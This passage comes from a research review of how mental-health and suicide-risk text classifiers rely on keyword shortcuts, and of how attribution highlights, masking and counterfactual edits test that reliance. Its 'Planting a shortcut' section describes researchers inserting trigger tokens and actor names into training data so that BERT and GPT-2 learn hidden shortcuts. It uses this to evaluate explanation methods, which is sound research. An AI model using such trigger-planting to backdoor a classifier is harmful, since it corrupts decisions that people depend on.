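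The string model's errors are more direct evidence that keywords mislead. In an audit of 800 posts, the style model was right about 253 that the string model got wrong. Of these, 195 were false alarms that Hassan attributes to keywords, in posts such as advertisements for counselling, and 58 were cases of distress expressed without the usual vocabulary. But strings also carry useful information. In a separate comparison, the grammar model was right and the string model wrong 682 times, while the reverse happened 667 times.

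### Labels made from clinical notes

In a study of hospital notes, Garg and colleagues show that surface cues remain even when a person reads every text. The notes come from ScAN, a dataset of hospital stays selected by billing codes for suicide and overdose. Garg and colleagues cite estimates that such codes capture only about 3% of suicidal thinking and 19% of attempts, so the dataset leaves out most patients whose risk nobody coded.

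The researchers examined 15,585 passages that the annotator had marked, looking for negation, references to the past and uncertainty. They used simple word matching to find terms such as "denies", "previous" or "may" within a window of three sentences. They also used ConText, a tool designed to determine whether such a term applies to the marked passage. In an invented note that reads "Denies fever. Says she wants to die. Appendix removed two years ago", word matching would find both a negation and a reference to the past, although neither applies to the wish to die.

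| Type of wording | Found by word matching | Found by the scope-aware tool | Methods disagree | Word matches the tool also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 6.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | About 48% |
| History | 19.6% | 8.4% | 13.4% | About 37% |
| Uncertainty | 9.4% | 1.0% | 8.8% | About 9% |

The methods agree on roughly nine passages in ten, but mostly because both find nothing. The last column, calculated from the other three, better shows how unreliable single words are. When word matching found a term of uncertainty, the scope-aware tool agreed in only about one case in eleven. The tool can also make mistakes, so these figures measure disagreement between the methods, not the error rate of word matching.

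A classifier trained on these labels could learn to rely on such terms as shortcuts. Word matching found references to the past more often in passages where suicidal thinking was marked present (27.8%) than where it was marked absent (16.1%). Training could therefore make "previous" raise the score for suicidal thinking, even where the word refers to an old operation. With the scope-aware tool, the gap is smaller (12.5% and 9.2%).

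Decisions made about the labels after annotation can create further cues. ScAN's annotator could mark a possible suicide attempt as "unsure", but the classifier developed alongside the dataset merges "unsure" with "negative". Terms of uncertainty appear in 17.1% of the unsure passages, compared with 1.7% of those describing intentional self-harm. After the merger, a word such as "possibly" could lower the classifier's score for a suicide attempt in cases where a clinician was in doubt.

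Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier, so these effects are predictions. They propose testing them by training classifiers with and without the merged categories and comparing the errors. They also recommend reporting results separately for each section of the notes, because both methods found no negation, history or uncertainty in 83.6% of passages from discharge summaries, compared with only 49.9% of passages from histories of the present illness.

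## When only keywords are highlighted, is the classifier at fault or the explanation?

A highlight that marks a swear word is faithful if the classifier relied on that word, and in that case it shows that the classifier is bad. The highlight isn't plausible, because no clinician would mark the word as evidence of suicide risk.

The reverse can also happen. A highlight may mark the words a clinician would choose although the classifier used something else. That highlight is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides a bad classifier. The commute post and the pet post can illustrate all four combinations:

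| Post | What the classifier used | What the display highlights | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | "fucking" | "fucking" | Yes | No |
| Pet | "sister's" | "manage fine without me" | No | Yes |
| Pet | "all his toys" and "without me" together | "all his toys", "without me" | Yes | Yes |
| Pet | "all his toys" and "without me" together | "Biscuit" | No | No |

The second row is the most dangerous. If the classifier learned to respond to "sister's" because family words were more common in the suicidal posts in its training data, it would also flag "Lunch at my sister's on Sunday". A reviewer who saw "manage fine without me" in red would have no reason to suspect this. Palikhe and colleagues say the tension between plausible and faithful explanations is well known for many kinds of model, and that the size and structure of language models make it worse.

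### Removing the marked words, or keeping only them

A reviewer can judge whether a highlight is plausible by reading it. To find out whether it is faithful, someone has to run the classifier again. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common measures, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020:

comprehensiveness = s(whole post) − s(post without the marked words)

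sufficiency = s(whole post) − s(marked words alone)

Here s is the classifier's score for the label it gave the whole post. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words lowers the score a lot. It should also have low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone keep the score high. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low number means the words suffice.

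Suppose a classifier scores an empty text 0.10 and gives these results for three posts:

| Post | Marked words | Whole post | Without marked words | Marked words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | "fucking", "killing" | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| "Nobody would notice if I died" | "died" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Pet | "without me" | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

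For the commute post, two words account for almost the whole score, so the highlight is faithful and the classifier is at fault. For the second post, "died" matters a lot but isn't enough by itself, so the classifier combined it with other words that the display leaves out. For the pet post, the marked words made almost no difference either way, so the highlight is unfaithful.

Together, the two measures also show whether the marked words interact with the rest of the post. The interaction score is comprehensiveness plus sufficiency, minus the difference between the scores for the whole post and the empty text. It is 0.61 + 0.10 − 0.71 = 0 for the commute post, where the classifier only added up points, and 0.55 + 0.50 − 0.75 = 0.30 for "Nobody would notice if I died".

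Low comprehensiveness can be misleading when a post contains two cues and either is enough to produce the classification. If "killing" and "dying" can each raise the score to its maximum, removing one leaves the score unchanged, even though the classifier relies on both. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in credit scoring, where a penalty triggered by either of two bad factors remains when only one improves.

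Like LIME, both measures depend on broken texts that were not in the classifier's training data. Without its marked words, the commute post begins "This commute is me." The marked words alone are "fucking killing". The scores for these texts partly reflect how the classifier handles broken language. Comprehensiveness may be high because removing the words broke the grammar, and sufficiency may be low because the classifier rates any two-word text as alarming. A developer can partly control for this by removing the same number of unmarked words and checking whether the score falls as far.

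### Measures that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs, which could be four words. It scores 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each marking two inputs.

They also use a third measure, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the actual change. In the example, the changes come from removing one input at a time.

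| Marked inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. Inputs 1 and 2 have the largest separate effects, so the explanation that marks them predicts the effect of each removal perfectly. But those two inputs alone score only 1, so the explanation's sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three.

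Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can only disagree like this when the effect of one word depends on other words. If a classifier adds up a score for each word, comprehensiveness is the total for the marked words and sufficiency is the total for the rest, so an explanation that does better on one always does better on the other. The measures are therefore most likely to conflict for classifiers that use context, the kind developers hope to build.

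Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts aren't measurement errors. A highlight might mean that the score depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which. They advise choosing a measure based on what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules that apply and the purpose it serves. Developers should then report their choice and the reasons for it.

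Their case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit. Suppose missed payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score, recent credit inquiries add 2.5, and a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 together but nothing separately. A Shapley method assigns 2 to each factor in that pair, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. A display limited to two words could likewise omit both words of an alarming two-word phrase and highlight two weaker words.

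In suicide screening, the advice means that different people need different measures. If busy moderators read little besides the coloured words, those words must be enough to support the flag, so sufficiency is the better test. A developer checking for dependence on keywords needs comprehensiveness, which measures whether the score holds up without them. If a published result gives only one of these measures, readers can't use it to answer the other question.

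### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a classifier on data with a known shortcut, then check whether the highlights find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens that didn't occur in the original texts and added examples in which those tokens determined the label. The extra examples made each dataset 20% larger. The shortcuts took three forms:

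- **Single word:** one token gives away the label.
- **Word in context:** a token gives away the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens gives away the label.

The classifiers learned these rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On ordinary test texts, the shortcuts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice the problem from that accuracy alone.

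The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted ones. These are the ranges for BERT across the three datasets, with LIME and integrated gradients on settings that generally worked well:

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
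| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |

The word-in-context column is the most relevant to lone keywords, because it covers cases like a classifier that responds to "killing" only when "myself" is present. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method found one of the two tokens and missed the other. A mental-health display would then show only the violent word in red, although the classifier needed both. LIME's near-perfect results on single words would not have revealed this problem.

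The simplest method, measuring the size of the gradient, did best. But size leaves out direction, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. The method also wasn't reliable on other networks. On an LSTM, an older recurrent design, its precision for two-token shortcuts was only about 0.5. Even for BERT, averaging the gradient's numbers instead of measuring their overall size reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Knowing that a highlight "uses gradients" therefore isn't enough to judge it.

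The method of removing words also affected the results. For the word-in-context shortcut in short review sentences, LIME's precision with BERT was 0.88 when it replaced words with the token for unknown words, and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them. These findings support the concern that unfamiliar texts distort explanations.

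In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural and much rarer cue. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify 24,862 film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of these, about 75 reviews, they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. When they put the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%. Putting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the classifier got every review with a mismatched name wrong.

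The cue didn't have to be perfectly consistent. In a test with rarer names, an actor's name that appeared in the expected class only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. This makes it more believable that a rare oddity such as "filler" in r/teenagers posts could affect a suicide classifier, although the model and task were different.

A few of the network's attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) responded to the names and pushed the prediction towards a label before the network had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which confirms that they were responsible for much of the shortcut.

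Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method. It distinguished planted names from random ones about as well as LIME and better than integrated gradients. It needed one run of the model, compared with LIME's 3,000. But they warn that if a classifier does read the whole text, the information may collect in the last token. The method could then highlight a full stop. Neither planted-word study tested SHAP, the method depression researchers use most.

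### Shortcuts that nobody expects

Bastings and Eshuijs and their colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted cues such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

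The attribution methods marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when a network didn't. On images with the tag, the highlights from the two kinds of network had average similarity scores from 0.45 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The methods also struggled to reveal reliance on background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

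Later in the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned them about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for those who saw scores for named concepts, such as stripes, and stayed at 3 for those who saw highlights.

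*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. Both papers focus on explanations, but a developer can also start from the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that first searches for attributes associated with a label, then tests causally which of them the classifier relies on. The second step is necessary because a classifier may have learned only some of the surface cues in its data. In a suicide dataset, the search could find both "killing" and "filler" without anyone having to notice them in a highlight.

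### Highlights compared with annotators' reasons

Mental-health researchers have more often tested plausibility. In *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data*, Saxena, Garg and Ansari (2022) used Reddit posts in which annotators had marked the cause of the writer's distress. The categories were bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships, alienation, and no stated reason. The researchers trained four neural networks to predict the category, then used LIME and integrated gradients to extract the top keywords for each post.

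They compared these keywords with the annotators' text by cosine similarity. They represented each word as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each text, and calculated a value that is close to 1 if the two averages point in nearly the same direction. The reported average similarity was 0.81. LIME scored higher than integrated gradients in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and category.

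The average agreement score of 0.81 is only slightly higher than the scores for posts with no stated reason, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that the keywords extracted from those posts may be random words that describe no reason. Averaging word lists makes many ordinary English texts look alike, so the measure needs a comparison with randomly chosen words.

The classifiers were also right only 45% to 51% of the time. They did worst on bias or abuse, with F1 scores from 0.17 to 0.30, yet their keywords for that category had similarities of 0.77 to 0.84 to the annotators' reasons. They did better on medication, with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.54, but the similarities were lower, from 0.69 to 0.82. Saxena and colleagues attribute the low similarities partly to medical terms that general-purpose word lists represent badly. Still, a classifier that was usually wrong about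 a category could produce keywords resembling the annotators' reasons.

### Evidence marked by clinical trainees

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, ran a competition with better reference highlights (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*). Teams received 162 posts to r/SuicideWatch by 125 people. Experts had already judged each person's suicide risk as low, moderate or severe. The teams had to highlight the phrases that supported each judgement and, in a second task, summarize the evidence.

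Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference phrases, following guidelines that covered emotions, thoughts and plans, behaviour, social support, diagnoses and other risk factors. A senior clinical psychologist supervised their training, during which they met to resolve disagreements. On 13 posts that both marked, their agreement was 0.96 on a version of F1 that allows partial overlap.

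The main score was recall. For each reference phrase, software found the most similar phrase in a team's submission, then averaged the similarities:

recall = (1/|E|) × Σ max R(e, h)

E is the set of reference phrases, e is one of them, h is a submitted phrase, and R is the similarity between e and h according to BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of the words. Precision is calculated the same way, but starting from the submitted phrases. A team could raise its recall by highlighting nearly everything, so the organizers also reported a version of recall that lowers the score when the highlights are longer than the reference.

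Prompted language models did well. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024) reports a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.922 when the prompt included examples. The first-place entry for highlighting, described in *Integrating supervised extractive and generative language models for suicide risk evidence summarization*, scored each sentence for suicide risk and negative sentiment and selected the sentences that were high on both.

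These are good results for finding evidence, but they don't measure faithfulness. The risk levels came with the data, so a team could do well without a classifier that predicted risk. If a language model is asked for evidence of risk and highlights "Everyone will manage fine without me", it has found a relevant sentence, but it hasn't explained why another system flagged the post.

Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, did start from a classifier. They trained a model related to MentalBERT to predict four levels of risk, including none, and used SHAP to find the phrases that contributed most to its predictions. The classifier's accuracy was 51%, compared with 25% for guessing. The highlights nevertheless reached a recall of 0.850. Some posts had no highlights because the team submitted only phrases it had used in its summaries.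 For the 111 people with complete highlights, recall was 0.958, although they caution that this figure isn't comparable with other teams' results.

A classifier that got about half of its cases wrong could therefore produce highlights that closely matched the clinical trainees' marks. One reason may be that much of a post on r/SuicideWatch is relevant to risk, so many different phrases would match something the trainees had marked.

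Preiss and Chen also edited SHAP's output before submitting it. They filled small gaps between phrases, so that "feeling" and "hopeless" became "feeling so hopeless", and deleted any phrase with only one meaningful word, so "killing" marked by itself would have been deleted. These edits made the highlights more readable but removed the evidence that would have shown whether the classifier relied on lone keywords. The recall of 0.850 is for SHAP's output after these edits.

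When Preiss and Chen checked 136 of the highlights by hand, they judged 88% acceptable, some of them only in combination with others. Another 6% didn't seem relevant to suicide risk and 5% were too short to carry enough meaning. Many began or ended in the middle of a sentence.

### When annotators mark different words

The agreement of 0.96 at CLPsych came from two people who had trained together, and other annotators agree less. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two hate-speech datasets in which annotators had marked the words behind their labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the marked words was 0.49 among three annotators of English posts and 0.62 between two experts who annotated Portuguese comments.

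Researchers usually keep only the words that most annotators marked. For the pet post, one clinician might mark the dog's bed and toys, another "without me", and a third the whole last sentence. The majority version would contain only "without me", so a highlight on the toys would count as an error even though one clinician had marked them. Muscato and colleagues recommend preserving such differences by giving each word a graded value, and found that this generally improved both models and evaluations.

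Their results also show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. They tested models trained on human rationales and used the models' attention weights as highlights. On the English data, the model with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.479, scored only 0.141 for overlap with the annotators' phrases. The model with the best overlap, 0.557, had a comprehensiveness of 0.380. A third model had the best sufficiency, −0.033, which means the marked words alone scored slightly higher than the whole post.

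On the Portuguese data, however, one model ranked first on all three measures. A model can therefore do well on both plausibility and faithfulness, but a developer has to measure both to know whether it does.

### What agreement with experts can prove

Highlights that match experts' marks direct a reviewer to passages worth reading, which is useful for a long post whichever words the classifier used. If a separate test has shown that the highlights are faithful, the match is also evidence that the classifier used words experts consider relevant.

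Without a faithfulness test, experts' agreement with a highlight is weak evidence about the classifier, and their disagreement doesn't show whether the classifier or the explanation is at fault. For example, experts will reject a display that highlights only the swear word in the commute post, whether the classifier relied on that word or the attribution method chose it wrongly. A developer who then switches to the attribution method that experts prefer may hide a real fault in the classifier. It is safer to test faithfulness first, then use experts' opinions of a faithful highlight to judge the classifier.

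The choice of posts matters as well. In "I'm going to kill myself", a program that searches for "kill" would mark the same word an expert would, so agreement can't show that a classifier uses context. Testing for context requires harmless posts with alarming words and worrying posts without them. The CLPsych organizers left out everyone the experts had judged to be at no risk, so the competition couldn't show what any system would highlight in a post like the one about the commute.

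## What happens when the keywords are hidden?

Masking can show whether a classifier depends on certain words, without using highlights. A researcher hides the same list of words in every post and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. The comprehensiveness measure instead removes the words highlighted in each post.

A masking test takes four steps:

1. Choose a list of words, such as the names of disorders.
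2. Hide them by deleting them, replacing them with a placeholder or deleting every sentence that contains one.
3. Decide whether to retrain the classifier on masked posts.
4. Compare the results on masked and unmasked test posts.

### Whether to retrain first

Hiding the keywords without retraining measures how much the existing classifier depends on them, though some of the drop in performance may come from gaps in the text that the classifier didn't see in training. Retraining with the keywords hidden measures how well a new classifier can do without them, so the result reflects the data more than the original classifier.

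Suppose "killing" and "alone" are both more common in suicidal posts than in others. A classifier trained on the full posts may rely almost entirely on "killing". If a researcher hides "killing" in the test posts, this classifier misses most of the suicidal ones. If the researcher retrains it on posts with the word hidden, it learns to use "alone" and may do nearly as well as before. The retrained classifier's performance would conceal the original's dependence on "killing", and it would still be matching a keyword.

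Placeholders can also spoil a test that includes retraining. If the listed words appear in 72% of the posts in one class and 1% of those in the other, a placeholder that replaces them becomes an excellent keyword for the retrained classifier. Deleting the words instead avoids this problem.

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and report results for posts that contain none of the listed words. These posts read normally, but they may be harder or easier to classify than the rest.

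Earlier studies have also hidden the names of disorders. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017) used a Reddit dataset built without terms for depression or diagnosis, and its model picked out phrases with a negative outlook instead. *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa* (2020) masked illness names in a transformer's test posts. In some cases, F1 fell from 0.82 when the masking covered 10% of the posts to 0.71 when it covered 50%, so the classifier depended on the names to some degree.

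### Four tests from 2026

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of three transformers to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish people who post in communities about seven disorders on the Chinese social network Weibo from other users. The classifier used either the community posts or the same people's wider timelines.

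*DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assessed YouTube video blogs for depression by giving a general language model the transcript, sound and pictures, with no training on depression data. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) separated posts on anxiety forums from posts on general forums such as r/AskReddit.

| Study | What was masked | Masked in training too? | Measure | Before | After |
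|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulila and colleagues, all categories | Condition names and Reddit terms | No | Macro-F1 | 0.844 | 0.753 |
| Boulila and colleagues, suicidal ideation | Condition names and Reddit terms | No | F1 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Jin and colleagues, community posts | Disorder names and clinical terms | Not stated | Macro-F1 | 0.953 | 0.936 |
| Jin and colleagues, wider timelines | Disorder names and clinical terms | Not stated | Macro-F1 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
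| Zhu and colleagues, words | Depression-related terms | No task training | Accuracy | 92.43% | 90.17% |
| Zhu and colleagues, sentences | Every sentence with such a term | No task training | Accuracy | 92.43% | 86.89% |
| Utsa | Words for anxiety, depression and stress; drug and forum names | Yes | F1 | 0.893 | 0.887 |

Most of the drops in performance are small when the keywords are hidden, which is evidence against the view that these classifiers do little more than look for the name of a disorder. But each test left other cues in place, some of which are also just words.

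### Why the score for suicidal ideation barely moved

Condition names appeared in 45.4% of Boulila and colleagues' test posts. Hiding the names lowered F1 from 0.764 to 0.537 for schizophrenia, from 0.884 to 0.800 for anxiety and from 0.758 to 0.711 for depression. Schizophrenia accounted for nearly two-thirds of the fall in macro-F1, though it had only 75 of the 22,380 test posts.

Macro-F1 was 0.792 on posts that named no condition and 0.753 on posts with the condition names masked. The researchers consider the first score a better estimate of performance without such names, because masking produces text unlike anything in the training data.

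The tiny fall for suicidal ideation is only weak evidence that the system doesn't need keywords, because almost any classifier would score well on that category. Suicidal posts made up 85% of the test set, so a program that labelled every post suicidal would reach an F1 of 0.92. The transformers reached 0.969. A model that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 0.945 with nothing hidden, so vocabulary alone can produce about half of the transformers' gain over 0.92. The researchers' examples from their list include "suicidal" but no swear words or violent verbs.

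The depression results are better evidence that the transformers use more than word counts. They scored 0.711 with condition names hidden, while the word-counting model scored 0.574 with every word visible. The transformers' most common remaining error was to label depression posts as suicidal, and context should help with that distinction.

The transformers may also have recognized where posts came from. The data merged five public collections, including the Kaggle dataset built from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. Masking Reddit terms such as "mods" and "throwaway" made almost no difference, but the researchers note that this doesn't rule out the influence of broader differences in source or style. On 916 posts from a separately collected dataset, F1 for suicidal ideation was only 0.718. A different mix of posts may explain some of the drop, but the drop is far larger than the 0.004 lost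 by hiding condition names.

Boulila and colleagues also chose which words to delete separately for each post. They took 98 posts that the combined system classified correctly although one of its three transformers was wrong, and deleted the five words whose attributions differed most between the correct transformers and the incorrect one. The combined system stayed correct on 41.8% of these posts, compared with 88.4% when they deleted five random words. A few words chosen this way can therefore strongly affect the classification, although the researchers caution that these may simply be the most informative words in the post.

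### Passing the test without using context

Jin and colleagues used logistic regression on weighted word counts, so after the keywords were masked, their classifier could rely only on other words. Its score on community posts still fell by only 0.017, so a small drop can't show that a classifier uses context.

Hiding disorder names lowered macro-F1 from 0.953 to 0.937, and hiding clinical terms as well lowered it to 0.936, so disorder names caused nearly all of the fall. The effect was largest for ADHD (0.953 to 0.910) and very small for depression (0.956 to 0.952). There was less to hide on the wider timelines, where only 4.6% of posts contained a disorder name or clinical term, compared with 19.7% of community posts.

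The researchers found people for the comparison group by searching for 20 everyday words, including "breakfast", "hot pot" and "fitness". The masking did not cover these words, so the classifier could also have used them to recognize people in that group.

Utsa's result looks more impressive at first. The listed terms appeared in 71.9% of posts from anxiety forums and 0.7% of the others, so a program that flagged every post containing one would reach an F1 of about 0.83. Hiding all the terms lowered the classifier's F1 by only 0.006.

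But this classifier's only input was 13 measurements of each post: six of sentiment, two of first-person pronouns and five of features such as length and punctuation. It never received the words themselves, so hiding "anxious" could affect the result only indirectly, for example by making the post seem less negative. A small fall was therefore likely from the start.

Utsa concludes that the classifier detects self-focused attention and doesn't depend on keywords. The two pronoun measurements alone reached an F1 of 0.870. But "I" and "my" can also be surface cues, because people on an anxiety forum mostly describe their own lives, while r/AskReddit is for asking other people questions. In transcripts of 35 clinical interviews, the more distressed participants also used more of these pronouns, but the difference was not statistically significant.

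### Hiding words and hiding sentences

In Zhu and colleagues' study, accuracy understates the effect of masking. Precision stayed close to 93% throughout, but recall fell from 93.7% to 89.0% when the researchers hid words and to 82.7% when they hid sentences. Of every 100 videos labelled as showing depression, the system missed about 6 with the full transcript, 11 with words hidden and 17 with sentences hidden. Hiding sentences nearly tripled the number of missed cases, which would be a serious loss in screening.

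This drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean the system is faulty. A sentence like "I was diagnosed with depression last year" is real evidence, and a clinician reading the transcript without it might miss the case too. The further drop when whole sentences were hidden also suggests that the system used more than the listed terms, because hiding the rest of each sentence would not have affected a program that responded only to those terms.

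The researchers masked the keywords only in the transcripts, so the language model still received audio that contained them. This probably made little difference, because accuracy was 57% with audio alone and 90% with the transcript alone.

The system performed well after masking but still sometimes misinterpreted context. Five clinicians reviewed its reasoning on 30 videos and found recurring mistakes. In one case, it treated a general statement about suicide risk as the speaker's own experience. In another, it treated a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as a sign of lasting sleep problems.

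### Nobody has hidden the swear words

The four studies focused on diagnoses, clinical terms and words for distress. No published mental-health study appears to have masked profanity or violent words, although they are frequently highlighted. Hassan's masking test removed all content words at once, so it can't isolate the effect of profanity or violent words.

*Depression detection in social media posts using affective and social norm features* (2023) offers the closest evidence on profanity. Its classifier receives a profanity score, which estimates how likely the text is to be profane. In one dataset, the score averaged 0.308 for depressed posts and 0.166 for others. In another, which scored users, the averages were much closer, at 0.150 for depressed users and 0.136 for others. These averages show that profanity correlates with the label, but not how well the classifier would perform if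 profanity were hidden.

*Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* reports a search for forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die" in the posts of 33 users whom a model had correctly classified as at risk. These words appeared 72 times, but only one instance was in a message directly about suicide. A more typical use was "my back is killing me". The model therefore identified most of these users without an explicit suicidal statement containing those words. It may still have responded to "killing" in harmless sentences, and masking the word would have tested that.

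Research on toxicity classifiers gives some reason to suspect that mental-health classifiers depend on keywords. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) found that existing toxicity classifiers were very sensitive to words related to violence but not to a text's style or context.

A test on swear words would be fairly easy to interpret. Deleting "fucking" from the commute post leaves a normal sentence with the same basic meaning, so a large drop in the score would show that the classifier relied on a surface cue.

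Violent words are harder to test because they are sometimes the evidence. Hiding "kill" in "I want to kill myself" should lower the score that even a very good classifier gives the post, so researchers would need to report results for harmless and suicidal posts separately. A classifier that used context well would give the commute post a low score with or without "killing", while one that depended on the word would flag the post only when the word was visible.

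## How can edited posts separate meaning from wording?

A counterfactual edit is a small rewrite that changes either the wording or the meaning of a post and keeps the other the same. Unlike masking, it can remove a word such as "kill" while keeping the post's meaning, and the edited post reads as normal writing, without gaps.

An auditor needs both wording edits, which remove the keyword but keep the meaning, and meaning edits, which keep the keyword but change what the writer is expressing.

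| Edit | Before | After | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the swearing | "I'm so fucking tired of being alive" | "I'm so tired of being alive" | Stay high |
| Replace the violent verb | "This commute is killing me" | "This commute is exhausting" | Stay low |
| Negate the statement | "I want to kill myself" | "I don't want to kill myself" | Fall |
| Make it a joke | "I want to kill myself" | "Karaoke with my boss on Friday, kill me now" | Fall |
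| Give it to a film character | "I want to kill myself" | "The detective mutters 'I want to kill myself' and the credits roll" | Fall |

A word's highlight should reflect how much the score changes when that word is removed. If removing a swear word barely changes the score, highlighting it in strong red would mislead the reviewer, even though the classifier worked well.

An edit that changes a post's meaning is harder to read from the highlight. SHAP can leave "kill" red in "I don't want to kill myself" and colour "don't" blue, as it did with "not suicidal". But the display should still account for the lower score. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the colours look the same, the reviewer can't see why. This could easily happen with software that rescales its colours to the strongest word in each post.

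Edits can also test other kinds of explanation. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a suicide-risk classifier that copies a phrase from the post as its evidence. The paper warns that exact copying doesn't prove the phrase drove the prediction, because the classifier reads the whole post. Rewriting the phrase and running the classifier again would help show whether it did. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does this with pictures. It edits what a model's explanation names, then checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture.

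### DECK: 23 tests for depression classifiers

Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, built an early set of such tests for this field. They trained BERT and two variants of it, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on two collections of tweets and a set of clinical interviews. They then ran 23 tests of three types:

- Two invariance tests swap "he" and "she". The classifier's label should not change.
- Four minimum functionality tests replace "I" and "my" with third-person words in texts labelled non-depressed, or do the reverse in texts labelled depressed. The classifier should still give the original label.
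- Seventeen directional tests add a sentence about having or not having a symptom from the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The classifier's confidence that the writer is depressed should not move in the wrong direction by more than 0.1.

One directional test added a reassuring sentence, such as "I never think about killing myself" or "My family is happy I am alive". RoBERTa passed in 61% of cases on the smaller Twitter collection, 66% on the larger one and 67% on the interviews. In the other cases, the added sentence raised the model's confidence that the writer was depressed.

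Keyword matching on "killing" probably explains only some of RoBERTa's failures on denials. When the added sentence was "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead", RoBERTa passed only 73% to 78% of the time. In about a quarter of cases, then, a plain statement of suicidal thinking made it less confident that the writer was depressed. A classifier that simply reacted to "kill" would rarely do that. RoBERTa's confidence seems to have changed erratically whenever a sentence was added.

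A classifier that ignores the added sentence also passes every directional test, so a pass can mean very little. The RoBERTa model trained on interviews ranked depressed texts above others barely better than guessing would (0.51, where guessing gives 0.5). Yet it passed more than 99% of cases on five tests that added cheerful sentences such as "I love doing all my activities!"

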